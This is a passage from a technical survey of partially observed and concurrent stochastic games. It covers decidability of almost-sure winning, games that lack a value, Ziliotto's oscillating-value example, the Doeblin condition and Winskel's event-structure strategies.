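Strong revelation removes this difficulty. Suppose every time a car passes, Player 1 has a 1% chance of noticing that the street is clear, and another car soon comes if they miss it. Player 1 can wait until they notice a clear street and then cross without risk. Because they eventually get a signal that removes all doubt, they don't have to wait for longer and longer silences.

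Almost-sure winning is EXPTIME-complete for strongly revealing POMDPs with any parity objective. The algorithm treats each belief set as a state and gives it the smallest priority of any state it contains. It then solves the resulting fully observed game.

The same method works for weakly revealing POMDPs with priorities 0, 1 and 2, which include Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. Player 1 wins if priority 0 occurs infinitely often or priority 1 occurs only finitely often. Player 1 never has to both succeed infinitely often and fail only finitely often, as they must in the milder street game.

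Checking whether a POMDP is strongly revealing takes polynomial time, while checking whether it is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete. Even if a POMDP has neither property, the algorithm can sometimes prove that Player 1 cannot win almost surely. This test gives every transition a small chance of revealing the new state, which makes the POMDP strongly revealing. Extra signals never hurt Player 1, so if Player 1 cannot win almost surely with these signals, the same is true without them. If Player 1 can win almost surely with the signals, the test is inconclusive for the original POMDP.

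*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that Player 1 can always achieve the value exactly in a strongly revealing POMDP with a parity objective. Therefore, if they can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1, they can win almost surely. Deciding whether they can get arbitrarily close to 1 is EXPTIME-complete for these POMDPs but undecidable for blind players.

These positive results cover only one-player games. Belly and colleagues prove that almost-sure co-Büchi winning remains undecidable in two-player games, even if every transition has a positive chance of revealing the new state.

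*Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) proves a decidability result for several players, but these players are allies. Each sees only part of the state, and together they must win whatever Nature, an outside force, does. Without restrictions, this problem is undecidable even for two allies with a reachability objective, because each may need an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about the other's beliefs.

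Berwanger and Mathew require the state to become common knowledge among the allies infinitely often in every play, meaning that they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on. They prove that the time between these moments then has a fixed upper bound. For parity objectives whose priorities the players can see, deciding whether the allies can win is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. Their model has no probabilities and they consider only sure winning, so the theorem does not cover two-player games with chance.

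### Decidability by objective and strategy

The next table applies to two-player games without a revelation condition. In the column for randomized strategies, either player may be better informed, and both see their own actions. In the other two columns, Player 2 sees everything. "Finite memory" covers both pure and randomized strategies.

| Objective | Winning | Randomized | Pure | Finite memory |
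|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Positive | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Reachability | Almost-sure | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Safety | Positive | Decidable | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Safety | Almost-sure | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Büchi | Positive | Undecidable | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Büchi | Almost-sure | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Co-Büchi | Positive | Decidable | Undecidable | Decidable |
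| Co-Büchi | Almost-sure | Undecidable | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Parity | Positive | Undecidable | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Parity | Almost-sure | Undecidable | Undecidable | Decidable |

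## Does such a game have a value, and can it be computed?

Two players share a bare wall that neither can ever see. Player 1 has one coat of red paint and Player 2 has one coat of blue. Each night, both secretly choose to paint or wait. New paint covers old, and if both paint on the same night, the wall turns blue. Player 1 wins if the wall is red from some night on, and Player 2 wins otherwise.

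Both players want to paint last. A strategy for Player 1 assigns a probability of painting to each night. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so after some night, the probability that Player 1 still paints is at most 1%. If Player 2 paints on that night, Player 1 wins with probability at most 1%. Player 1 therefore cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning. By the same argument, Player 1 can win with probability at least 99% against any strategy of Player 2.

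The two sides of the equation that defines the value are therefore 0 and 1, so the game has no value. It is a simplified version of a game by Shmaya, which Gimbert and colleagues describe as "pick the largest integer". Each player can still win with positive probability by painting on a random night, so qualitative determinacy does not help here.

If both players could see the wall, the value would be 0, because Player 2 could wait until the wall was red and then paint over it.

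### Public moves

In each round of a Blackwell game, both players choose a move at the same time and then learn each other's move. The payoff depends on the whole infinite sequence of moves. Donald Martin proved in 1998 that every Blackwell game with a bounded Borel payoff has a value. Borel payoffs include every objective in this report, and more generally any that can be built in countably many steps from events decided within finitely many rounds.

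David Blackwell proved the theorem in 1969 for a smaller class of objectives, which includes visiting a target infinitely often. *Blackwell Games* (Vervoort, 2018) proves it for a larger class that contains all parity objectives. Some restriction on the payoff is necessary, because the axiom of choice implies that there are payoffs for which even a game with alternating, fully visible moves has no value.

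Martin's theorem for Blackwell games, which have no hidden state, also holds for games with states that both players observe. Gimbert and colleagues extend it to games with hidden states, provided both players receive the same signals and these include both players' actions. Every such game with a Borel payoff has a value.

The proof replaces the hidden state with the public record of actions and signals. Suppose the record so far is $h$. The probability that the game produced $h$ while passing through a particular sequence of states $x$ is a product of two factors. One factor, $W(h)$, contains the probabilities with which the players chose the actions in $h$. The other, $\alpha(x,h)$, contains the transition probabilities. Bayes' rule gives

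$$\Pr(x \mid h)=\frac{W(h)\,\alpha(x,h)}{\sum_{x'}W(h)\,\alpha(x',h)}=\frac{\alpha(x,h)}{\sum_{x'}\alpha(x',h)}.$$

The strategies cancel out, so players with the same signals always share a belief distribution. Gimbert and colleagues show that this also holds for infinite records. They replace the original payoff with its expected value given the record. The payoff then depends only on the record, which the players see, so Martin's theorem applies.

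### Reachability needs no public signals

Every reachability game has a value, whatever the players see. Gimbert and colleagues prove this more generally for games in which each round yields a reward and the payoff is the highest reward that occurs. Reachability games are the special case where the reward is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere.

Let $v_n$ be the value of the game in which Player 1 has only $n$ rounds to reach the target. This value exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because each player has only finitely many pure strategies for $n$ rounds. More rounds cannot hurt Player 1, so $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots$, and these values approach a limit $v$. Player 1 can get as close to $v$ as they like by playing optimally for enough rounds.

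To show that Player 2 can hold Player 1 to $v$, let $K_n$ be the set of Player 2's strategies that keep the probability of reaching the target within $n$ rounds at or below $v$. Each $K_n$ is non-empty and compact, and contains $K_{n+1}$, so some strategy belongs to all of them. This strategy keeps the probability of ever reaching the target at or below $v$.

Player 2 has a strategy that achieves the value exactly, but Player 1 may only be able to approach it, like the runner in Hide-or-Run.

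This proof does not apply to the wall game because no finite number of rounds settles the game in Player 1's favour. Even if the wall is red after a million nights, Player 2 may still have paint left.

### One informed player is not enough

A game can lack a value even when one player has full information. Gimbert and colleagues show this with a game in which Player 2 sees everything and Player 1 sees nothing. Each player waits or acts, and the game continues until someone acts.

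| What happens | Average payoff to Player 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever acts | 0 |
| Both act for the first time in the same round | 0 |
| Player 1 acts first | –1/2 |
| Player 2 acts first, and Player 1 acts later | 1/2 |
| Player 2 acts first, and Player 1 never acts | –1/2 |

Player 1 can guarantee only –1/2. Against any strategy of Player 1, Player 2 can wait until Player 1 is very unlikely to act later, and then act. By then, Player 1 either has acted too early or will probably never act.

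Player 2 cannot hold the payoff that low without knowing Player 1's strategy. Suppose Player 2 acts at some point with probability $q$ if Player 1 only waits. Player 1 can wait forever and get $-q/2$, or act so late that Player 2 has almost certainly acted if they ever will, which gives about

$$q\cdot\tfrac12+(1-q)\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)=q-\tfrac12.$$

Player 2 wants to minimize the larger of these two numbers. Both equal –1/6 at $q = 1/3$. The game has no value because –1/6 is larger than –1/2. Player 2's perfect information helps little, since Player 1 reveals nothing by waiting.

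### Moves that become known late

A player does not need to see the opponent's moves immediately. If each player in the wall game learned of the other's move a year later, Player 2 could wait for the news that Player 1 had painted and then paint over it, so the game would again have value 0.

Shmaya proved in 2011 that every game with a Borel winning condition has a value if each player can eventually tell any two different infinite plays apart. Arieli and Levy (2015), in *Determinacy of Games with Stochastic Eventual Perfect Monitoring*, extend the theorem to random signals, with which a player may become more and more confident about a past move without ever being certain.

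For example, suppose Player 1 chooses L or R once, and Player 2 then sees a coin toss in every round. In round $n \geq 1$, the coin shows heads with probability $1/2+\alpha_n$ after L and $1/2-\alpha_n$ after R. The bias $\alpha_n$ decreases towards 0, so each toss gives Player 2 less information than the one before. By a theorem of Kakutani, Player 2 can determine the choice with probability 1 from the infinite sequence of tosses exactly when the sum of the squares $\alpha_n^2$ is infinite. The sum is infinite for $\alpha_n = 1/(2\sqrt{n+1})$ but finite for $\alpha_n = 1/(2(n+1))$.

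Arieli and Levy compare two conditions that require such learning for infinite plays. Under the weaker condition, for any two given plays, the full sequence of signals reveals with probability 1 which one occurred. This does not guarantee a value. There are uncountably many plays, and a player who can tell any two apart may still be unable to work out from the signals which of two random ways of playing was used. The stronger condition guarantees a value. It also requires the signals to reveal which way of playing was used, whenever the two almost surely produce different kinds of play.

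Under the stronger condition, each player eventually becomes nearly sure of a past move, nearly sure that the other is nearly sure, and so on up to any chosen level. But there may never be a time when this holds at all levels at once, so even this condition does not guarantee that past moves become common knowledge. Arieli and Levy leave open whether their theorem extends from winning conditions to general Borel payoffs.

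### Long-run averages

Suppose each round yields a reward between 0 and 1, and Player 1 wants a high average over a long game of unknown length. The game has uniform value $v$ if, for every small error $\varepsilon > 0$, Player 1 has a single strategy that guarantees an average of at least $v-\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently long game, and Player 2 has a single strategy that keeps the average at or below $v+\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently long game.

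When both players see the state and all past moves, the uniform value always exists. According to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), early results covered only special classes of games, and Mertens and Neyman proved the general theorem in 1981. Gimbert and colleagues show that, with no assumption about signals, a game also has a uniform value if the reward is 0 until play enters a state it never leaves, where the reward is fixed and non-negative.

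Public signals do not guarantee that a game has a uniform value. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, constructs a seven-state game without one, even though the players take turns, see the rewards and always have the same information. Jean-François Mertens had conjectured in the 1980s that the values of longer and longer games always converge, and that a player who knows at least as much as the opponent can guarantee the limit. Ziliotto's game disproved both conjectures.

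We can describe the game using two rooms, one red and one blue. Player 1 earns 1 for every round spent in the red room and 0 for every round in the blue room. Player 2 controls the exit of the red room, and Player 1 controls the exit of the blue room. Each exit has a trap, and neither player can see whether it is armed. Using an exit moves play to the other room if its trap is off, but keeps play in the same room forever if the trap is armed.

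Each room's trap is armed when play enters. If the player in control waits, both players see a fair coin toss. Tails arms the trap again. In the blue room, heads switches off an armed trap with probability 1/2, so after $n$ heads in a row the trap is still armed with probability $2^{-n}$. In the red room, only every second head in a row can switch off an armed trap, with probability 3/4. The risk that the trap is still armed therefore falls from 1 to 1/4 to 1/16. In the blue room, Player 1 can also choose risks of 1/2, 1/8 and so on.

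A player who waits for a lower risk spends more time in the bad room. To see how long is worth waiting, suppose the game stops after each round with a small probability $\lambda$, and Player 1 wins if it stops in the red room. This is equivalent to adding up the rewards with a discount of $\lambda$ per round. A player who takes a risk of $r$ needs about $2/r$ rounds to get enough heads in a row, so a visit to the bad room is the last one with probability about

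$$r+\frac{2\lambda}{r}.$$

The first term is the risk of the trap, and the second is the chance that the game stops during the wait. The sum is smallest when $r=\sqrt{2\lambda}$.

If $\lambda = 2^{-21}$, the game lasts about two million rounds on average and the best risk is 1/1,024. Both players can choose it, so the value is about 1/2. If $\lambda = 2^{-23}$, the game lasts about eight million rounds on average and the best risk is 1/2,048. Player 1 can choose this risk, but Player 2's nearest options are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096.

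| Risk of the trap | Average wait | Chance that the game stops during the wait | Chance that the visit is the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 2,046 rounds | 0.024% | 0.122% |
| 1/2,048 | 4,094 rounds | 0.049% | 0.098% |
| 1/4,096 | 8,190 rounds | 0.098% | 0.122% |

Player 2's visits are therefore more likely to be the last, by a ratio of 5 to 4, and the value is about 5/9. In a game four times as long as this one, the best risk is 1/4,096, which both players can choose, and the value returns to about 1/2. The value keeps oscillating between 1/2 and 5/9 as the game gets longer. A uniform value would have to be close to the values of all sufficiently long games, so none exists.

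When there are finitely many states and the players observe them, the discounted value satisfies polynomial equations in $\lambda$, so it cannot oscillate forever. In Ziliotto's game, the players have infinitely many possible beliefs about the trap, one for each number of heads in a row, and their best choice among these keeps changing.

The same problem can occur when the game has a fixed number of rounds. Ziliotto spaces the available risks further apart, so that Player 1 can choose only powers of $2^{-r}$ and Player 2 only powers of $4^{-r}$. The upper limit of the oscillation is then

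$$\frac{2^r+2^{-r}}{2^r+2^{-r}+2},$$

which is 5/9 for $r=1$ and about 0.94 for $r=5$. A larger $r$ also makes the oscillation slower, and for large enough $r$ the values of the games with exactly $n$ rounds also fail to converge.

Ziliotto also gives a version without the public coin, in which the players see only each other's actions and produce the coin tosses themselves by randomizing, as in the matching game. Another version has no limit value even though one player sees the state and the other is blind. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, find a similar failure in games where the players' interests are not completely opposed.

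The length of a round can also affect whether the value converges. In *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*, Novikov (2024) constructs a related game with public signals whose value does not converge when rounds have a fixed length, but does when they become arbitrarily short. This is plausibly because beliefs then change almost continuously, so neither player has to skip over the best level of risk. When states are observed, shortening the rounds makes no such difference.

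Ziliotto's game does have a value if the payoff is a Borel function of the infinite play, such as the upper limit of the average reward. The theorem of Gimbert and colleagues applies because all signals are public. Having a uniform value is a stronger condition, because a single strategy must do well for every sufficiently large number of rounds. The table shows which values are guaranteed to exist.

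| Payoff | Any signals | Same signals for both, including the actions | State and actions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability or safety | Always | Always | Always |
| Any Borel payoff | Not always | Always | Always |
| Long-run average, uniform value | Not always | Not always | Always |

### Why the value can be impossible to compute

The value of a reachability game always exists, but an algorithm may be unable to compute it. The algorithm can solve the game for one round, two rounds and so on, as finite-horizon solvers do, and the results approach the value from below. If the value is above 1/2, one of these results eventually exceeds 1/2. Otherwise, the algorithm may run forever, because it cannot compute how much more Player 1 could gain from additional rounds.

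Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can compute or even approximate the value of a game with one blind player and no opponent. The following argument, based on a coin test by Freivalds, shows why.

A simple program with two counters can, at each step, add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it or check whether it is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it eventually halts. We turn a program into a game in which Player 1 has to spell out a complete run, from start to halt, one symbol at a time. Player 1 writes the counters as tally marks and copies them at every step, adding or removing one mark when the program requires it.

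The game has to detect copying errors, but it has only finitely many states and so cannot count the marks. It can toss coins instead. Suppose Player 1 writes $n$ marks and then copies them as $m$ marks. Before each run, the game secretly picks one of two tests with equal probability:

- The trusting test tosses 11 coins for every mark in both blocks. All of them show heads with probability $2^{-11(n+m)}$.
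- The suspicious test picks one of the two blocks at random and tosses 22 coins for each of its marks. All of them show heads with probability $\frac12\left(2^{-22n}+2^{-22m}\right)$.

If $n=m$, these probabilities are equal. If Player 1 has made a mistake, the suspicious test is more likely to show only heads, by a factor of

$$\tfrac12\left(2^{11(n-m)}+2^{11(m-n)}\right) > 1{,}024.$$

The game applies the chosen test to every copy in the run, and the test produces a vote if all coins show heads. The factors for the separate copies multiply, so the two votes are equally likely after a correct run, but a suspicious vote is more than 1,024 times as likely as a trusting one if the run contains any mistake. The game's state only needs to record whether any coin has shown tails.

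Votes are extremely rare, so Player 1 has to write out many runs. The game ends after seven votes, and Player 1 reaches the target unless all seven are suspicious. If the program halts, Player 1 can repeat the correct run and win with probability $1-2^{-7}$, or about 99.2%. If it never halts, every complete run contains a mistake, and Player 1 wins with probability at most 7/1,024, or about 0.7%.

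An algorithm that decided whether Player 1 can reach the target with probability above 1/2 would therefore decide whether the program halts, and so would one that approximated the value with an error of at most 0.4. With more coins and more votes, the two probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1 and 0, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than always answering "1/2", which is off by at most 1/2.

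The same is true of long-run averages, because we can set the payoff to 1 in every round after Player 1 reaches the target. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite POMDP has a uniform value, so the only difficulty is computing it.

### When old beliefs fade

The voting game is hard because it remembers its votes forever. If the effects of the past fade, approximation becomes possible.

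Suppose a lamp is on or off, and two blind players each choose a bit in every round. They see each other's bits but not the lamp. If the bits match, the lamp changes according to matrix $A$, and otherwise according to $B$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives the probabilities of "on" and "off" if the lamp is on now, and the second row gives them if it is off. If the players think the lamp is on with probability $p$, this probability becomes $0.2+0.7p$ after $A$ and $0.3+0.3p$ after $B$.

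Now compare two starting beliefs, one certain that the lamp is on and the other certain that it is off:

| After | Lamp certainly on at first | Lamp certainly off at first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| $B$ | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| $A$ | 0.599 | 0.452 | 0.147 |

Every round multiplies the difference by 0.7 or 0.3. After 13 rounds, it is at most $0.7^{13}\approx 0.0097$, whatever the players do.

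This makes it possible to replace the infinitely many beliefs with a finite grid. Suppose we allow only the probabilities 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, and round to the nearest one after every round. Each rounding adds an error of at most 0.0005, but the next round shrinks the existing error $e$ to at most $0.7e$. The total error therefore never exceeds

$$\frac{0.0005}{1-0.7}\approx 0.0017.$$

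The resulting game has 1,001 states, and both players always know the current state. By Mertens and Neyman's theorem, it has a uniform value, which known algorithms can approximate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average reward in the grid game differs from that in the original by at most 0.0017 for any sequence of moves. A finer grid gives a better approximation.

If the lamp never changed, $e$ would not shrink, and the rounding errors could add up without limit.

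### The Doeblin condition

Signals complicate this argument, because a surprising signal can magnify a small difference between two beliefs. In *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026) study games in which both players see all actions and the same signals, but not the state. They require only that beliefs have some chance of coming together.

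Such a game satisfies the Doeblin condition if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there are a time $m$ and a probability $\delta>0$ with the following property. For every pair of strategies $\sigma$ and $\tau$, there is a belief $\bar b$ such that, from every starting belief $b$,

$$\Pr\nolimits^{b}_{\sigma,\tau}\left(\lVert B_m-\bar b\rVert_1\le\varepsilon\right)\ge\delta.$$

Here $B_m$ is the players' common belief distribution at time $m$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the differences between the probabilities of each state. The belief $\bar b$ may depend on the strategies but not on where play started.

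Chatterjee and colleagues prove that every game with this property has a uniform value, and that this value is the same for every starting belief. If an algorithm can compute $m$ and $\delta$ from $\varepsilon$, it can also approximate the value to any precision.

Their finite game also uses a grid of beliefs, but rounds much less often. It divides time into long blocks. Within a block, its state records the grid point at which the block started and everything the players have seen since, which together determine the exact belief. At the end of the block, the game rounds this belief to the nearest grid point and starts the next block there. Each block has only finitely many possible histories, so the game is finite.

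To show that rounding does little damage, the proof runs the original game and the grid game side by side with the same strategies. After a rounding, their beliefs may drift apart. But in every stretch of $m$ rounds, each has a chance of at least $\delta$ of coming within $\varepsilon$ of the same $\bar b$. Both do so with probability at least $\delta^2$, and their beliefs are then at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The probability that this fails $w$ times in a row is at most

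$$(1-\delta^2)^w,$$

which becomes as small as desired for large $w$.

Once the beliefs are close, the two games continue with the same strategies until the end of the block, and their expected average rewards over that time differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the blocks are long enough, the time before the beliefs become close hardly affects the average. Errors do not build up across blocks, because the beliefs can become close again in each one.

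This proves that an algorithm exists, but not that it is practical. In the lamp game, some sequence of moves over 13 rounds has probability at least $4^{-13}$, or about one in 67 million. The general proof uses this bound as its $\delta$. For $\varepsilon=0.02$, its formula then gives blocks of more than $10^{20}$ rounds, and the finite game needs a state for every history within a block. The grid of 1,001 beliefs works only because old beliefs in the lamp game fade after every sequence of moves.

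### Which games forget enough?

Two simpler properties imply the Doeblin condition:

- A blind game is ergodic if every sufficiently long sequence of moves makes all starting beliefs nearly equal. It is enough that each transition matrix has a column with only positive entries, meaning that some state can follow every other.
- A game with signals is primitive if there is a number of rounds after which every state can have led to every other, whatever the players did and whichever signals they received.

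The lamp game has both properties. Chatterjee and colleagues also give an example that has neither but still satisfies the Doeblin condition. It has two states and a single action. In each round, with probability 1/2, the players receive a signal that the new state is the first one, which makes all starting beliefs equal. If this signal never arrives, a player who started out certain of either state stays certain, so the players are likely but not guaranteed to forget their starting beliefs.

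Another natural condition requires two starting beliefs to become nearly equal only after histories that are possible from both. This is too weak to guarantee a uniform value: Chatterjee and colleagues show that Ziliotto's game, which has no uniform value, satisfies it. Play stuck in the red room never produces the same signals as play stuck in the blue room, so the condition does not compare them.

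The Doeblin condition rules out such games, because two beliefs, each certain of a different permanent state, can never coincide. It also excludes many of the reachability games in this report, such as those in which Player 2 can either get caught or escape for good. Chatterjee and colleagues say that their results apply to reachability because a long-run average can express it, but the results apply only when the resulting game satisfies the condition.

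Even under the Doeblin condition, no algorithm can decide whether the value is above a given number $x$. Increasingly accurate approximations eventually settle the question unless the value is exactly $x$, in which case every approximation is still consistent with a slightly larger value. The problem is undecidable even for one blind player when every transition matrix has a positive column. If the players see the state, an algorithm can solve it.

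Chatterjee and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can check the Doeblin condition, but an algorithm can check in exponential space whether a blind game is ergodic or a game with signals is primitive. It is also open whether the exact value of a primitive game can be computed, since the known undecidability proof uses blind games that need not be primitive.

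## How are concurrent strategies defined when moves have no common clock?

Every game so far has been played in rounds. A team whose members work far apart may have no shared clock to divide play into rounds. Suppose Player 1 is a team of guards and Player 2 a team of thieves at a site with two distant gates. If the thieves open both gates on the same night, nobody may know which opened first, and the order may not matter.

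In *Distributed Games and Strategies*, Winskel (2016) describes games without a common clock by recording only which moves depend on which others. The theory comes from the study of programs that run on many machines at once.

### Moves ordered by cause

Let $f$ and $b$ be the openings of the front and back gates, and let $c$ be the closing of the road, which the guards can do once both gates are open. In an event structure, $c$ depends on $f$ and $b$, which do not depend on each other, so there is only one play with these three moves. If we wrote plays as sequences, $f, b, c$ and $b, f, c$ would be two different plays.

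An event structure is a set of events with two relations:

- Causal dependency is a partial order. If $e \le e'$, then $e'$ cannot occur without $e$. Each event depends on only finitely many others.
- Consistency tells us which finite sets of events can occur in the same play. Every single event is consistent, and so is every subset of a consistent set. A consistent set stays consistent if we add something on which one of its events depends.

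A configuration is a set of events that may have occurred by some point in a play. It must be consistent and contain every event that its members depend on. The gate example has five configurations: $\emptyset$, $\{f\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{f,b\}$ and $\{f,b,c\}$. Two events conflict if they cannot occur in the same play. They are concurrent if they can occur in the same play and neither depends on the other.

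An event structure becomes a game once we assign each event to a player. One example is the one-night guarding game, which game theorists usually present with coins and call matching pennies. Each player lays down a coin, and Player 1 wins if both show the same side. Player 1's moves $H_1$ and $T_1$ conflict, as do Player 2's moves $H_2$ and $T_2$, but each player's moves are concurrent with the other's. There are nine configurations: the empty one, four in which one player has moved, and four in which both have.

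### What a strategy may do

A strategy for Player 1 in a game $A$ is a second event structure $S$ with a map $\sigma: S \to A$ that assigns each event in $S$ a move of the game. The map sends configurations to configurations and never sends two events in the same configuration to the same move.

The strategy needs its own event structure because it may contain several versions of a move. Suppose the guards have a bell and want to ring it as soon as either gate opens. An event occurs only after everything it depends on, so a single ringing event that depended on $f$ and $b$ would have to wait for both gates. $S$ therefore contains two ringing events, one that depends on $f$ and one that depends on $b$. The two ringing events conflict, so the bell rings only once.

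Winskel requires two more conditions:

- **Receptivity:** whenever the game lets Player 2 make a move, $S$ contains exactly one event for that move at that point.
- **Innocence:** the only immediate dependencies that $S$ may add to those of the game are ones in which a move of Player 1 waits for a move of Player 2.

In matching pennies, Player 1 may wait for $H_2$ before playing $H_1$, but cannot make Player 2 wait for $H_1$. Under innocence, Player 1 also cannot impose an order on two of their own concurrent moves. For example, if two guards send messages from different places, the message sent second may arrive first.

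These conditions come from a strategy called copy-cat. It works like someone who plays chess on two boards, as White on one and Black on the other, and copies each opponent's moves onto the other board. Copy-cat only passes moves between the two opponents, so connecting it to a strategy should leave that strategy unchanged. Rideau and Winskel proved in 2011 that this happens exactly when the strategy is receptive and innocent. *Games and Strategies as Event Structures* (Castellan, Clairambault and colleagues, 2016) gives a self-contained account of this result.

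### Adding probabilities

Player 1 does not know how likely Player 2's moves are, so a strategy cannot assign a probability to a whole play. Winskel, in *Distributed Probabilistic and Quantum Strategies*, instead gives each finite configuration $x$ of $S$ a number $v(x)$ between 0 and 1. This is the probability that Player 1 makes their moves in $x$, provided that Player 2 makes theirs. The function $v$, called a valuation, has to satisfy three conditions:

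1. Normalization: $v(\emptyset) = 1$.
2. Independence: if $y$ adds only moves of Player 2 to $x$, then $v(y) = v(x)$.
3. Drop condition: if $x_1, \dots, x_n$ each add only moves of Player 1 to $y$, then

$$v(y)-\sum_{I}(-1)^{|I|+1}\,v\Big(\bigcup_{i\in I}x_i\Big)\;\ge\;0,$$

where $I$ ranges over the non-empty subsets of $\{1,\dots,n\}$ for which the union is a configuration.

The left-hand side of the third condition is the probability that Player 1 makes their moves in $y$ but then completes none of the $x_i$. For two configurations, it is $v(y) - v(x_1) - v(x_2) + v(x_1 \cup x_2)$, and the last term is omitted if $x_1$ and $x_2$ conflict.

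Suppose Player 1 chooses a side in matching pennies by tossing a fair coin, without waiting for Player 2. The valuation is:

| Configurations | $v$ |
|---|---|
| $\emptyset$, $\{H_2\}$, $\{T_2\}$ | 1 |
| The six that contain $H_1$ or $T_1$ | 1/2 |

Normalization holds because $v(\emptyset)=1$. Independence holds because adding $H_2$ or $T_2$ never changes the value. For example, $\{H_1\}$, $\{H_1,H_2\}$ and $\{H_1,T_2\}$ all have the value 1/2. The drop condition needs checking only at the three configurations in the first row, because Player 1 has no moves left in the others. At each of the three, the drop is $1-\frac12=\frac12$ for one of Player 1's moves and $1-\frac12-\frac12=0$ for both together.

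If each 1/2 were 0.6, the second drop would be –0.2, so this would not be a valid strategy. If each were 0.4, the drop would be 0.2, which is the probability that Player 1 never lays down a coin.

The definition requires independence only between opponents. Suppose one guard locks the front gate with probability 1/2, another locks the back gate with probability 1/4, and both gates end up locked with probability 1/4. These numbers, from an example of Winskel's, satisfy the drop condition. The probability that only the back gate ends up locked is $\frac14-\frac14=0$, so the second guard locks the back gate only if the first locks the front. Neither move depends causally on the other, but the two are correlated, since independent guards would lock both gates with probability 1/8. The definition thus lets teammates share a random draw without exchanging messages during play.

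### How two strategies produce an outcome

To play a strategy $S$ of Player 1 against a strategy $T$ of Player 2, we look for configurations of $S$ and $T$ that make the same moves in the game. We then combine what the two strategies wait for. A matched pair can occur in play only if this creates no loop in which moves wait for one another. The probability attached to the pair is the product

$$v(x) = v_S(x_S)\cdot v_T(x_T).$$

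If both players toss fair coins in matching pennies, $v_S(\{H_1,H_2\})=\frac12$ and $v_T(\{H_1,H_2\})=\frac12$, so both coins show heads with probability 1/4. Each of the other three results also has probability 1/4. Player 1 therefore wins with probability 1/2.

Winskel proves that the product is again a valid valuation. Each move belongs to only one player, so it can lower only one of the two factors, and every drop in the product is a drop in $v_S$ times a drop in $v_T$. The proof requires the game to be race-free, which means that moves by different players never conflict when both are available.

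Strategies can also connect different games. A strategy from $A$ to $B$ plays both games side by side, with the players' roles reversed in $A$. Given another strategy from $B$ to $C$, we can match the moves that the two strategies make in $B$ and then hide them. For example, if a driver waits for a call from headquarters, and headquarters waits for an alarm before calling, hiding the call leaves the driver waiting for the alarm.

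Composing two winning strategies gives another winning strategy. A winning strategy from $A$ to $B$ therefore turns any winning strategy for $A$ into one for $B$.

### Why matching pennies needs access levels

The definition so far lets Player 1 wait for Player 2's coin and then match it. Player 2 can likewise wait for Player 1's coin and then show the opposite side. If both wait, their strategies have only the empty configuration in common, so nobody ever moves. If Player 2 instead waited and then matched, the pair $\{H_1,H_2\}$ would occur in both strategies, but each player would be waiting for the other's coin. *Concurrent Strategies as Street Fibrations* (Paquet and Winskel, 2026) identifies such loops with deadlocks.

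Winskel's *Winning, Losing and Drawing in Concurrent Games with Perfect or Imperfect Information* describes the same problem in rock, paper, scissors. If an empty play counts as a win for Player 1, they can win by waiting for Player 2's sign and beating it. To rule this out, Winskel gives each move an access level. The levels are partially ordered, and a move may depend only on moves at equal or lower levels. This applies both to dependencies in the game and to those a strategy adds.

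In matching pennies, we can put Player 1's moves on one level and Player 2's on another. If the levels are incomparable, neither player can wait for the other. If Player 2's level is lower, only Player 1 can wait.

To find the value in each case, we have to decide who wins if a coin is missing. Suppose a player loses if they are the only one who fails to move. The value then depends on what a stall, in which nobody moves, is worth to Player 1:

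| Who can wait for the other | Stall is a loss | Stall is half a win | Stall is a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only Player 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Only Player 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If both players can wait, the game's value is the payoff of a stall, because Player 1 can ensure a match or a stall by waiting, and Player 2 can ensure a mismatch or a stall the same way.

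If neither player can wait, each can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, as in the one-night guarding game, since an opponent who does not move only makes this easier. Neither player can do better against the other's coin toss, and Winskel (2017) proves in *Event Structures, Stable Families and Concurrent Games* that any such pair of strategies determines the value of the game. The value therefore no longer depends on how we score a stall.

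The value is 2/3 because a player who waits for the other to move may wait forever. Suppose Player 1 waits with probability 1/3 and otherwise lays down a coin at random. If Player 2 moves, Player 1 wins with probability $\frac13\cdot1+\frac23\cdot\frac12=\frac23$. If Player 2 never moves, Player 1 wins whenever they did not wait, which also has probability 2/3. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 2/3 by not moving with probability 1/3 and otherwise choosing a side at random.

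Clairambault, Gutierrez and Winskel use access levels to interpret a version of independence-friendly logic, in which a formula can require one choice to be independent of another. In this logic, matching pennies corresponds to the claim that for every side of a coin, someone can name that side without knowing which one it is.

Access levels can also describe the Blackwell games of the previous section. Each round has two incomparable levels, one for each player, and both lie above the two levels of the previous round. A move can therefore depend on anything from earlier rounds, but not on the opponent's current move. The traditional definition also requires players to keep moving. Winskel expresses this requirement through total strategies, which have no chance of stopping while Player 1 can still move.

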